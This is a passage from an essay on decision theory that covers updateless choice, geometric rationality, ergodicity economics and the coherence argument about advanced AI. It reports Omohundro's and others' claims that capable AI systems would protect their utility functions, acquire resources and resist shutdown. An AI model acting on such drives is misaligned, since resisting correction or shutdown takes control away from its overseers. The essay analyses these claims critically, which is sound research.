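Some critics of expected utility theory have proposed replacements. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) recommends abandoning the theory for both people and AI systems. It claims support from two research programmes that it says reached the same conclusion separately: updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the online forum LessWrong, and ergodicity economics, which comes from the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a third alternative, geometric rationality. Only geometric rationality clearly violates independence, though people say all three do.

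### Updateless choice

Most agents update. They observe something, discard the possibilities it rules out, and choose what is best given the rest. An updateless agent instead chooses a whole policy before observing anything and then follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

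where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, the agent returns f*(X) and has nothing more to work out.

The standard test case is from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't have promised to pay, and you will never meet Omega again.

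Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only costs the agent $100, but an updateless agent still pays. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, notes that the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both refuse at that point, although both would have favoured agreeing to pay before the toss.

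One early commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about a third. An updateless agent's policy therefore depends heavily on its initial beliefs about beings it may never meet, and the agent doesn't revise that policy when it meets Omega.

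Paying doesn't violate independence, though it can seem to, because the agent would rather keep $100 than lose it and yet prefers a policy with an even chance of losing it. Independence applies to two mixtures that share the same third prospect, and these policies don't share one, since heads brings $10,000 under one and nothing under the other. The agent is choosing between a gamble, with an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and a sure zero. Anyone who maximises expected money takes the gamble. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes the more general point that an updateless agent can have a numerical utility function and obey independence when it chooses its policy.

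The agent gives up separability. If it were simply offered the choice between keeping and losing $100, it would keep the money, but it pays Omega because of what would have happened on a branch that can no longer occur.

An expected-utility maximiser had no such conflict in the ticket tree, because nothing it did on the 11 tickets could affect what the other 89 paid. Omega's prediction makes the payoff on one side of the coin depend on what the agent would do on the other. An expected-utility maximiser that updates on the toss therefore has the same conflict as the running agent, and before the toss it would spend up to $4,950 to bind itself to pay.

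The problem is worse in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Always refusing is a dominated plan, because it is certain to gain you nothing while always paying is certain to gain you $9,900.

This is awkward for anyone who defends independence by pointing to dominated plans, since here separability leads an expected-utility maximiser to one. They could reply that the agent did badly only because it couldn't bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory this way in other cases where it leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. The defence would also excuse the sophisticated agent in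 the running example, which pays $10,000 only because it can't bind itself to decline the swap.

A defender of independence can still reply in two ways. They can treat problems with predictors as a special case, or they can say that the person who refuses Omega only misses a gain, whereas the agent in the running example gives up money it already had. The second reply is weak because, as in the case of free information, it makes the verdict depend on where the agent starts.

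### Does an updateless agent need a utility function?

Updateless decision theory began with doubts about independence. In *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked whether the axiom makes sense when people are unsure who or where they are in the world. In his example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

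Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be effective. If you both press A, there is a 50% chance that neither of you is protected, whereas if you both press C, one of you certainly is. But for you individually, C gives a 50% chance of each vaccine. If getting vaccine A and getting vaccine B are equally good, independence implies that C is no better than either.

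The puzzle disappears if each outcome describes what both people get. "Both get A" and "one gets each" are then different outcomes, and C is the best choice by ordinary expected utility. But, as Wei Dai observes, the probability that you are the original then no longer affects the decision.

Nesov replied that the problem arises for every kind of uncertainty, and that an agent should choose one overall strategy instead of separate actions. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that you should keep the $100 because the game is over and giving it up can't earn you money in another branch. This argument again relies on separability, and Omega's game gives someone who accepts separability no reason to change their mind.

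Two months later, Wei Dai set out the updateless approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its agent is an AI with its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. *Anthropic Decision Theory* applies the same approach to cases like the vaccine problem, where an agent may be one of several in the same position.

Garrabrant went further in a 2022 comment on the LessWrong discussion *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers*, calling expected-utility maximisation a theoretical mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes or implies that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. His example is a passage by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent sees how a coin landed and then considers only the remaining gamble.

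This fairly describes the arguments from choice over time, which all need separability. An argument Benja Fallenstein made in 2012 looks like an exception. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Fallenstein imagined a genie that compares complete plans for every possible situation and picks one, so it never has to reconsider. She argued for independence on the grounds that you should already think better of an action if one result of an experiment would make it look better and the other would make it look no worse.

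This is the reasoning of Savage's businessman, and the agent in the running example violates it by preferring L1 to L2. The reasoning depends on how the agent would rank the two lotteries after updating, so an agent that doesn't update can reject it, even if it chooses a complete plan as the genie does.

Garrabrant's point removes an argument for independence without providing one against it. If we replace expected utility in McAllister's rule with the running agent's formula, the agent goes on in the ticket tree and declines the swap, as the resolute agent did. With expected utility, it accepts the swap. Both agents are updateless, but only the first violates independence. Garrabrant himself says only that rational agents don't have to have a utility function.

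Wei Dai's own version kept expected utility. In the discussion of the 2026 post, he recalls describing it in the original write-up as a temporary placeholder for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics, and says that, as far as he knows, the problem is still open.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant's own alternative does break independence. It is a rule for choosing on behalf of several parties, who may be different people or one person's competing desires. For each lottery, work out each party's expected utility, then multiply the results. The lottery with the highest product wins. (If some parties matter more than others, their expected utilities get larger exponents.)

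Suppose two people both want a prize that can't be divided. Giving it to the first yields utilities (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). The rule multiplies the two people's expected utilities, so each option scores 0. A fair coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. The two-way version of independence requires any mixture of two equally good options to be just as good as they are, so the rule violates it by ranking the toss above both.

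With slightly different options, the rule violates the weak version too. Suppose the options are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which score 0.10 and 0.09. The first scores higher, so independence requires the rule to rank it above an even chance of the two. But the even chance gives the parties 0.55 and 0.5 on average, which scores 0.275, so the rule ranks it above both options. The running agent, by contrast, dislikes such mixtures.

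Garrabrant's main example doesn't involve tossing a coin on purpose. Alice and Bob, a married couple, must choose where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and where they would certainly go. These utilities fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
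| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.504 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If they could choose only between Atlanta and Boston, they would pick Boston. But if a job in California is likely, they plan on Atlanta in case it falls through, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Their preference between Atlanta and Boston depends on what happens if the job comes through, which independence forbids.

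Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. If the couple consider only the two remaining cities, they will want to switch to Boston, and would pay a little to do so. Garrabrant has them go to Atlanta anyway, because they still count the chance Bob had as a benefit to him, even though he didn't get the job. Geometric rationality therefore violates independence in how it ranks lotteries, and Garrabrant protects it from exploitation by also giving up separability. A couple who followed the same rule but considered each decision afresh would be as vulnerable to money pumps as any other sophisticated agent that violates independence. They might also keep tossing a coin for an indivisible prize, as the mother might if she ignored her first toss.

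A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what the couple would have to do to obey independence. Suppose Alice, Bob and the couple as a unit all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the couple is indifferent whenever Alice and Bob both are. Then the couple's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, Atlanta gets 1.2 and Boston 1, so they choose Atlanta whether or not California is possible. If Bob's utilities counted twice as much, they would choose Boston in both cases. Neither weighting lets them favour Alice to make up for Bob's having had better chances.

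Many people will feel that a fair couple should leave such room. In 2010, a LessWrong writer called Academian proposed a defence of independence that allows for this if the preference for fairness is weak. On this view, ranking a coin toss no higher than a direct gift in the theory means only that you wouldn't accept a worse chance of something important to have the toss, though you may still like the toss a little more.

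The geometric rule requires far more than that. With the indivisible prize, it ranks a 99% chance that nobody gets anything, followed by a fair toss in the remaining 1%, above giving the prize to either person for sure. The lottery scores 0.005 × 0.005, while giving the prize to either person for sure scores zero. The zeros make this case extreme, but even with the options (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the rule ranks a 39% chance of nothing for both people, with a coin toss between the options otherwise, above the better option for sure. Concern for fairness may justify some waste, but this seems too much.

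In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant suggests that evolution may have inclined people towards this way of choosing, but he warns that some of his arguments are weak. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) rebuilds the idea from smaller pieces because its author found the original explanation hard to follow.

The evolutionary argument starts from Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the share of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth. Given enough time, Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money. Kelly betting maximises the geometric mean of one person's wealth across the possible results of a bet. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies independence. Garrabrant's rule instead maximises the geometric mean of different parties' expected utilities, which violates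 independence.

### Growth-rate maximisation

Ergodicity economics starts from the same facts about repeated bets. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time in one history equals its average across many parallel histories at one moment. Wealth often isn't ergodic. Suppose that in each round, a fair coin flip either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so mean wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so over a long run you lose about 5% a round.

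A gambler who started with $1,000 and had 50 wins and 50 losses would have about $5 after 100 rounds. The mean across all gamblers would be over $131,000, because a few would become very rich.

The proposed rule is to maximise the growth rate of your wealth over time. Under this rule, you would bet a quarter of your wealth each round if you could choose your stake. A win then multiplies your wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, for a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. The rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when bets multiply wealth, as here, and expected money when they add or subtract fixed sums. If wealth changes in some other way, the rule amounts to maximising the expected value of a different function of wealth.

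*On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent who follows this rule is a resolute chooser, who evaluates the entire sequence of bets, picks the best strategy and carries it out without reconsidering at each step. It claims to be the first to connect the rule with resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that resolute agents must either act against their preferences or change them. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this agent does neither, because they want the highest long-run growth at every step.

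Several commenters doubted that this agent violates anything. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth obeys independence and makes the same choices in the repeated bet. It refuses to stake everything, because that would lower the expected logarithm by 0.053 a round, and it stakes a quarter of its wealth if it can. It also sticks to its plan, as any dynamically consistent agent does, so sticking to a plan isn't evidence of resolute choice. One commenter asked for a case in which the agent would choose differently if it considered only what was still possible. There is no such case with logarithmic utility, so the agent satisfies separability, reduction and dynamic consistency.

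The author answers that the two agents choose differently when the process changes. Suppose you have $1,000 and one branch of a lottery offers a coin toss that would leave you with $1,500 or $600. If the other branch contains bets that multiply your wealth, the author would apply the logarithm to the whole lottery, and you should decline the toss. If it contains bets that add fixed sums, you should maximise expected money and accept. Changing the contents of one branch would then reverse your preference in the other, which would violate independence.

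This version, though, gives up reduction rather than separability, the premise that resolute agents reject. Suppose the toss is the last bet you will ever make. It gives you an even chance of $1,500 or $600, whether we describe a win as adding $500 or as multiplying your wealth by 1.5. The rule values the toss differently under the two descriptions, so the probabilities of the final amounts don't settle what a prospect is worth. The author accepts something close to this, saying that the agent's preferences concern both wealth and the process that produces it. Expected utility could represent such preferences only by including the process in the outcomes, which the author considers trivial.

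Some commenters thought the divergence was smaller than it looked. The logarithm is almost a straight line for bets that are small compared with your wealth, so with $1,000, both agents accept a fair coin toss to win $10 or lose $9. They disagree about large bets, such as a toss to win $1,000 or lose $900. The average gain is $50, so an agent following the rule for fixed sums accepts, while one with logarithmic utility refuses. But one loss would leave you with $100, too little to cover another. Logarithmic utility seems the better choice for somebody who cares about long-run growth.

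Another commenter objected that the rule can't compare every pair of prospects, which would violate completeness. The author replied that you apply a different function to each. But that gives one growth rate in per cent and another in dollars. Suppose an agent with $1,000 can choose between the quarter-stake bet and a series that brings in $10 a round on average. After 100 rounds, the typical result is about $1,860 for the first and $2,000 for the second. After 1,000 rounds, it is nearly $500,000 for the first and $11,000 for the second. The agent can't rank them by their growth rates alone, because it also needs to know how long it will play or what it wants the money for.

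The post also defends the Allais and Ellsberg choices on the grounds that a large safety net in one branch lets you take more risk in the other, so your choice should depend on both. As a commenter pointed out, Allais choosers do the opposite. They take the safe option when the 89 tickets pay a million and gamble when those tickets pay nothing. The million on those tickets also wouldn't be much of a safety net, since someone who gambles, draws one of the other 11 tickets and loses doesn't receive it.

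On Ellsberg's urn, the argument is that growth depends on the chance of winning, p, in such a way that unknown odds lower its average. At even odds, for someone who stakes a share f of their wealth, the post gives the growth rate as

p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

and calls it concave in p, meaning that the curve bends downwards. But for a fixed stake this is a straight line. If you stake 20% and p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average rate is a loss of about 2% a round, exactly as it is when p is known to be one half. The post adds that people who don't know the odds can't choose the best stake. That is true, but it is a reason to want information about the urn, which an agent with logarithmic utility would want too. Ellsberg's bets also pay a fixed $100, so there is no stake to adjust.

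The post's reply to Stuart Armstrong is stronger. Armstrong argued on LessWrong in 2009 that dropping independence makes little difference to someone who faces many gambles. If the gambles are independent of each other, have limited variance and their results add together, the spread of the total shrinks relative to its mean, so anyone who isn't risk-loving should choose by the mean. The author points out that this fails when the results multiply, as the bet on +50% or −40% shows. An agent who cares about its typical long-run wealth shouldn't maximise expected money in that bet, but expected utility theory doesn't require this, because utility need not be linear in money.

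The arithmetic of compounding also doesn't settle what a person should want. One commenter imagined having a dollar and needing two to buy something, with the +50% or −40% bet as the only way to make money. Two wins in a row would be enough, so playing gives at least a one-in-four chance of getting the two dollars, while refusing gives no chance. Another imagined staking $100,000 for ten rounds while holding a far larger fortune that can't go into the game. That person has little reason to care that the stake will probably shrink, and the average result is a gain of about $63,000.

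## What the coherence argument about advanced AI needs

Anyone can program a simple agent to follow one of these alternatives. People who make the coherence argument doubt that a highly capable AI system would keep following one, unless that alternative amounted to expected-utility maximisation. They expect any other system to waste things it values, and capable systems to stop doing that.

### How the argument developed

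The argument seems to go back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who in 2007 tried to derive expected utility theory from a lack of "vulnerabilities". In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he used the result to predict how advanced systems will behave. He starts with a chess-playing robot, which he thinks would be dangerous unless its builders took special precautions. He says an expected utility can always represent a system's preferences unless the system has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources without benefit. He therefore expects advanced systems to approximate economic rationality, and to protect their utility functions from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources.

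In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies the idea to independence. Many people prefer $24,000 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Yudkowsky puts such a person in a game with a switch. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends unless it shows 34 or less. At 12:05 he looks at the switch and pays $24,000 if it is set to A, or $27,000 with a chance of 33/34 if it is set to B.

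The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player pays a penny to move it to B. If the game continues after the roll, the player pays another penny to move it back to A, and has then spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

Only a naive player loses money this way. A sophisticated player would foresee moving the switch back and so leave it at A, while a resolute player would pay one penny and leave it at B. The running agent would never touch the switch, because it slightly prefers A both before and after the roll.

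In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that a large family of coherence theorems supports it, all pointing to the same mathematical structure. If we can't see your behaviour as having that structure, he writes, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

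The argument that came out of these writings has three steps:

1. An agent that we can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated plans.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated plans.
3. So we will be able to describe sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

Many writers then add that such systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters for AI safety.

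### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, reviews the theorems people usually cite. He finds that none of them shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated plans.

| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses |
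| Savage | A similar result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Any link to losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for preferences between propositions | Any link to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent a set of bets that is certain to lose if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in a non-standard way | Any constraint on preferences |
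| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any link to losses or preferences |
| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, because it concerns dominated policies. In the ticket tree, it counts against the sophisticated running agent, which pays $10,000 and ends up poorer on every ticket than it had to be, but not against the resolute version, which keeps its million. With the running agent's utilities, keeping the million maximises expected utility for anyone who thinks the one losing ticket is at least 1.236 times as likely as the ten $5M tickets put together. The running agent knows that the losing ticket is only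 a tenth as likely as those ten, but the theorem requires only that some probabilities fit the policy, not that they be the agent's own. So the resolute agent passes this test while violating independence.

Thornley also finds that Omohundro ignores continuity in his own derivation, and ignores completeness by assuming that preferences without cycles must form a ranking. For lotteries, Omohundro relies on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, who assumed every axiom except independence and claimed only qualified support for independence.

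Many readers thought Thornley had attacked a definition that nobody uses. One commenter compared his title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some voting systems don't meet their assumptions. The commenter defined a coherence theorem as any proof that agents who follow certain principles will have a certain property. Thornley replied that people may use the term as they like. Under the commenter's definition, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem counts as a coherence theorem, but it still can't support the first step of the argument.

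The same commenter said that hardly anyone believes every advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, and that a very powerful system could violate them on one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent who doesn't maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated plan in at least one possible situation. His argument doesn't rely on such situations being rare.

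Thornley is right about the theorems, but the looser usage does point to something provable. We can restate Gustafsson's basic pump as a conditional theorem about agents that violate weak independence. It applies if they would pay a small price for what they prefer, look ahead, ignore closed branches (separability) and care only about final probabilities. These conditions describe how an agent chooses. Gustafsson can defend separability as a requirement of rationality, but as Thornley points out, someone predicting what AI systems will do has to show that those systems will choose this way.

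Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity, so continuity remains a problem even if all those pumps work. Hammond's patient, who considers the chance of partial recovery only to break ties in the chance of full recovery, has no utility function but always gets something in return for what they give up. So the first step of the argument is false as it stands. But the patient acts almost exactly like someone who maximises the chance of full recovery, so this exception makes little difference to predictions.

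### Agents with preference gaps

Completeness is a more serious problem for the argument. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, in which case it will prefer whichever one is slightly improved. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But the agent may instead have a preference gap, and then a small improvement may not create a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none if the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the egg and the album would need the same utility, and the egg with the dollar would then have a higher utility than the album.

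AI systems could have such gaps for ordinary reasons. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested that forming a preference about every possible trade might take a system too many resources, or that a system might learn gaps by imitating people.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this, and Gustafsson later discussed it. The agent can take the egg now or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the loss of a dollar, so it may move on and then take the egg minus a dollar. If it does, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

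But the agent's preferences didn't force it to do so. Gustafsson addresses this gap with a further argument. By separability, taking the egg minus a dollar can't be irrational once the egg is no longer available. But passing up the egg and then taking the egg minus a dollar is irrational, so the mistake must have been passing up the egg. He concludes that agents are generally required to take the egg in such a decision tree, and he uses this requirement to build another money pump that forces the agent into a loss.

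Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that passed up the egg will then take the album. This blocks both of Gustafsson's pumps and, Thornley argues, every other pump for completeness.

The policy also never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the whole tree and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, which leaves only C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Turning down A could therefore only lead to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

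The policy needs an exception for choices made after a gamble has been settled. Suppose someone turns down $100 in favour of a coin toss for $300 or nothing, loses, and is then offered $99. Under the original policy they couldn't accept, because $99 is less than the $100 they turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

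The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a different rule, under which the agent trades only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following this rule avoids the loss in Chang's pump but can miss a gain. Suppose it holds the egg, can swap it for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so it never makes the first swap and never gets the dollar.

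In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns Thornley's idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may choose any plan it still finds acceptable, unless another such plan strictly dominated it earlier. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule, whether naive or sophisticated, neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. The results also cover uncertainty, though for naive agents they require that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle among them contains a strict preference.

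Another commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that an agent that keeps its choices consistent with its past ones may come to look as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. If an agent keeps meeting options it hadn't known about, its past choices can fill in some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen shows that some will always remain. Still, an observer who sees the mule make only one trip can't tell whether it prefers hay or can't compare the two.

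Agents with gaps in their preferences can still satisfy independence. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent is like a committee of expected-utility maximisers that prefers one prospect to another only if all its members do. If one member gives the egg a utility of 10 and the album 8, another does the reverse, and a dollar is worth 0.001 to each, adding a dollar to the egg won't make them agree. Mixing the egg and the album with the same third prospect shrinks each member's margin but never reverses it, so the committee satisfies independence.

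The committee can also prefer one gamble to another when it has no preference between their prizes on either result of a coin toss. One gamble pays the egg on heads and the album on tails. Another pays the album and a dollar on heads, and the egg and a dollar on tails. However the coin lands, the committee has no preference between the two prizes. But before the toss, both members value the first gamble at 9 and the second at 9.001. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that rational agents must prefer the second gamble in cases like this, because it gives them the same chances of prizes they prefer.

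### Why the running agent can't escape so cheaply

Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If completeness isn't a requirement, those arguments no longer show that every agent must obey the other axioms. But they still apply to the agent in the running example, because its preferences are complete.

Thornley's policy doesn't help the running agent either. If the agent enters the ticket tree, it has turned down $990,000. If one of the 11 tickets then comes up, it chooses between the million and R. Neither is worse than $990,000, so the policy allows it to take R. A sophisticated agent foresees this and still pays for the exit.

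To keep its million without paying, the running agent must turn down R while strictly preferring it, or let the 89 closed tickets change what it prefers. The agent with the gap only had to take the album instead of something it didn't prefer to the album, so it never had to act against its own preferences.

Both agents let the past affect their choices, so both violate separability in Gustafsson's sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the arguments about preference gaps give strong reason to doubt that rationality requires separability. A defender of independence can adopt a weaker form of separability, which lets closed branches settle choices that an agent's preferences leave open, but not override a strict preference. The agent with the gap can then use Thornley's policy, while the running agent still has to take R. So the pump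 against the running agent needs only this weaker form, and the success of Thornley's policy gives no reason to reject it.

### Would anything make AI systems more coherent?

An agent may have preferences that could lead to a loss and never change them. Grace describes three ways the possibility of loss might lead to change. The agent might reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might favour consistent agents, or consistent agents might do better in competition.

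Grace's example is an assistant that buys a customer a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The customer now pays an extra dollar a week for classes they can't attend. She argues that if the assistant actually wants its customer to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, even though its behaviour perfectly fits another utility function, one that, as in Shah's construction, values exactly this series of purchases.

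Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep similar preferences, with fewer conflicts between them. An agent that treated a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls would be more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing some strange sequence of trades. It would then work against itself less often and so pursue its goals more effectively. She therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

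*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent has to notice its inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority, want to become coherent because of that risk, and be able to change its preferences. Grace, the main author, doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She remarks that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although machines may change much faster.

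Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that acting like an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent gains nothing from being immune to money pumps that nobody sets up, and a swindler can still lie to a perfectly coherent agent. Bales also points to company boards, which often decide by majority vote. Voting can give a board cyclic preferences even when every director's preferences are transitive, yet commercial competition hasn't eliminated the practice.

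Coherence may also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms. An agent with such a utility function may have to settle for approximately maximising it. If the agent insisted on satisfying the axioms instead, it might do badly by that function.

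Competition could even protect agents whose preferences don't fit expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect such preferences, and by von Widekind on how they can be stable under evolution. A single seller of exits from the ticket tree could charge the agent in the running example nearly $15,000. If many sellers competed and an exit cost them nothing to provide, the price would fall towards zero, and the agent would lose almost nothing by violating independence.

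These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will become fully coherent, but they don't rule out some pressure towards coherence. If a company's agent regularly paid $10,000 to avoid offers it could simply decline, the company would want to fix the agent.

### Obeying independence or committing to a policy

The company could stop those payments without making the agent obey independence. Suppose first that the running agent can rewrite itself for free before it enters the ticket tree. It would judge the possible changes by its current preferences:

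| Change | What the agent then does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays $10,000 to leave | 0.995 |
| Obey independence, with the same utilities | Goes on and accepts the swap | 0.992 |
| Commit to declining the swap | Goes on and keeps the million | 1 |

The agent would rather keep paying than become an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities, because it pays to avoid L2 and that maximiser would choose L2.

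The running agent could also become an expected-utility maximiser with more cautious utilities. If its successor assigned zero utility to getting nothing and valued $5M at less than 1.1 times as much as $1M, the successor would decline the swap. But the successor would also choose L3 over L4, and the running agent values L4 as much as a sure $500 and L3 only as much as a sure $146. The running agent can instead get L1 in one situation and L4 in the other by committing to the best plan in each.

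The same reasoning applies to any agent that can commit itself to any policy without losing anything by doing so. It could commit to doing whatever an expected-utility maximiser would do in its place. So becoming an expected-utility maximiser can't give it anything better, by its current standards, than it could get by committing to a policy, and may give it something worse.

Commitment is demanding in practice, because the agent has to compare whole plans. If it is demanding enough, the current agent might accept a successor that obeys independence, even though doing so would mean giving up some of what it wants.

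Commenters on Thornley's post observed that his policy takes memory, and that an agent with preference gaps could avoid this by filling in the gaps. In terms of the committee, it could let one member make all the decisions, and every choice would still be acceptable to at least one of the original members. The agent in the running example has no such member, because no expected-utility function agrees with both of its Allais preferences.

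A company will select agents by its own standards. Suppose it ranks them by how much they make on average in the ticket tree. The expected-utility agent ties with the naive and recursive agents at $1.39M, ahead of the resolute agent at $1M and the sophisticated agent at $990,000. The company would reject the sophisticated agent, which pays for the exit, but keep the naive and recursive agents, which also violate independence.

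Over a wide enough range of problems, an agent that maximises average takings would rank first, and that agent obeys independence. But it would rank first because the company ranks agents by their averages, whether or not anyone ever tried to exploit them. If the company ranked agents by the least they could end up with, it would choose the resolute agent in the ticket tree, because that agent always keeps its million.

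## How AI agents are built and how they choose under risk

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI agents, also ranks agents by their averages. An agent gets a number called a reward after each step and learns to act in ways that raise its expected total reward. Anyone who trains an agent this way has already chosen expected utility as the objective, with total reward as the utility. Engineers who want a more cautious agent sometimes choose a different objective, and then face the same problems as the agent in the running example.

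### The Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning describes the environment as a set of states. The current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is. The value of a state is the most reward the agent can expect from there on, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

For each action a, the formula adds the immediate reward R to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then weights the result by the probability P of reaching that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

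If the only reward in the ticket tree is the square root of the final sum in millions, without discounting, then working backwards from the end gives the start a value of 1.114, the same as L2 has in a single draw. This method finds the best plan without comparing whole plans.

This works because all three premises of the argument for independence hold. V(s) depends only on what can follow s, so separability holds. An average of averages equals a single average over the final results, so reduction holds. And when the agent reaches a state, the action that looks best is the one in the best plan, so the agent is dynamically consistent.

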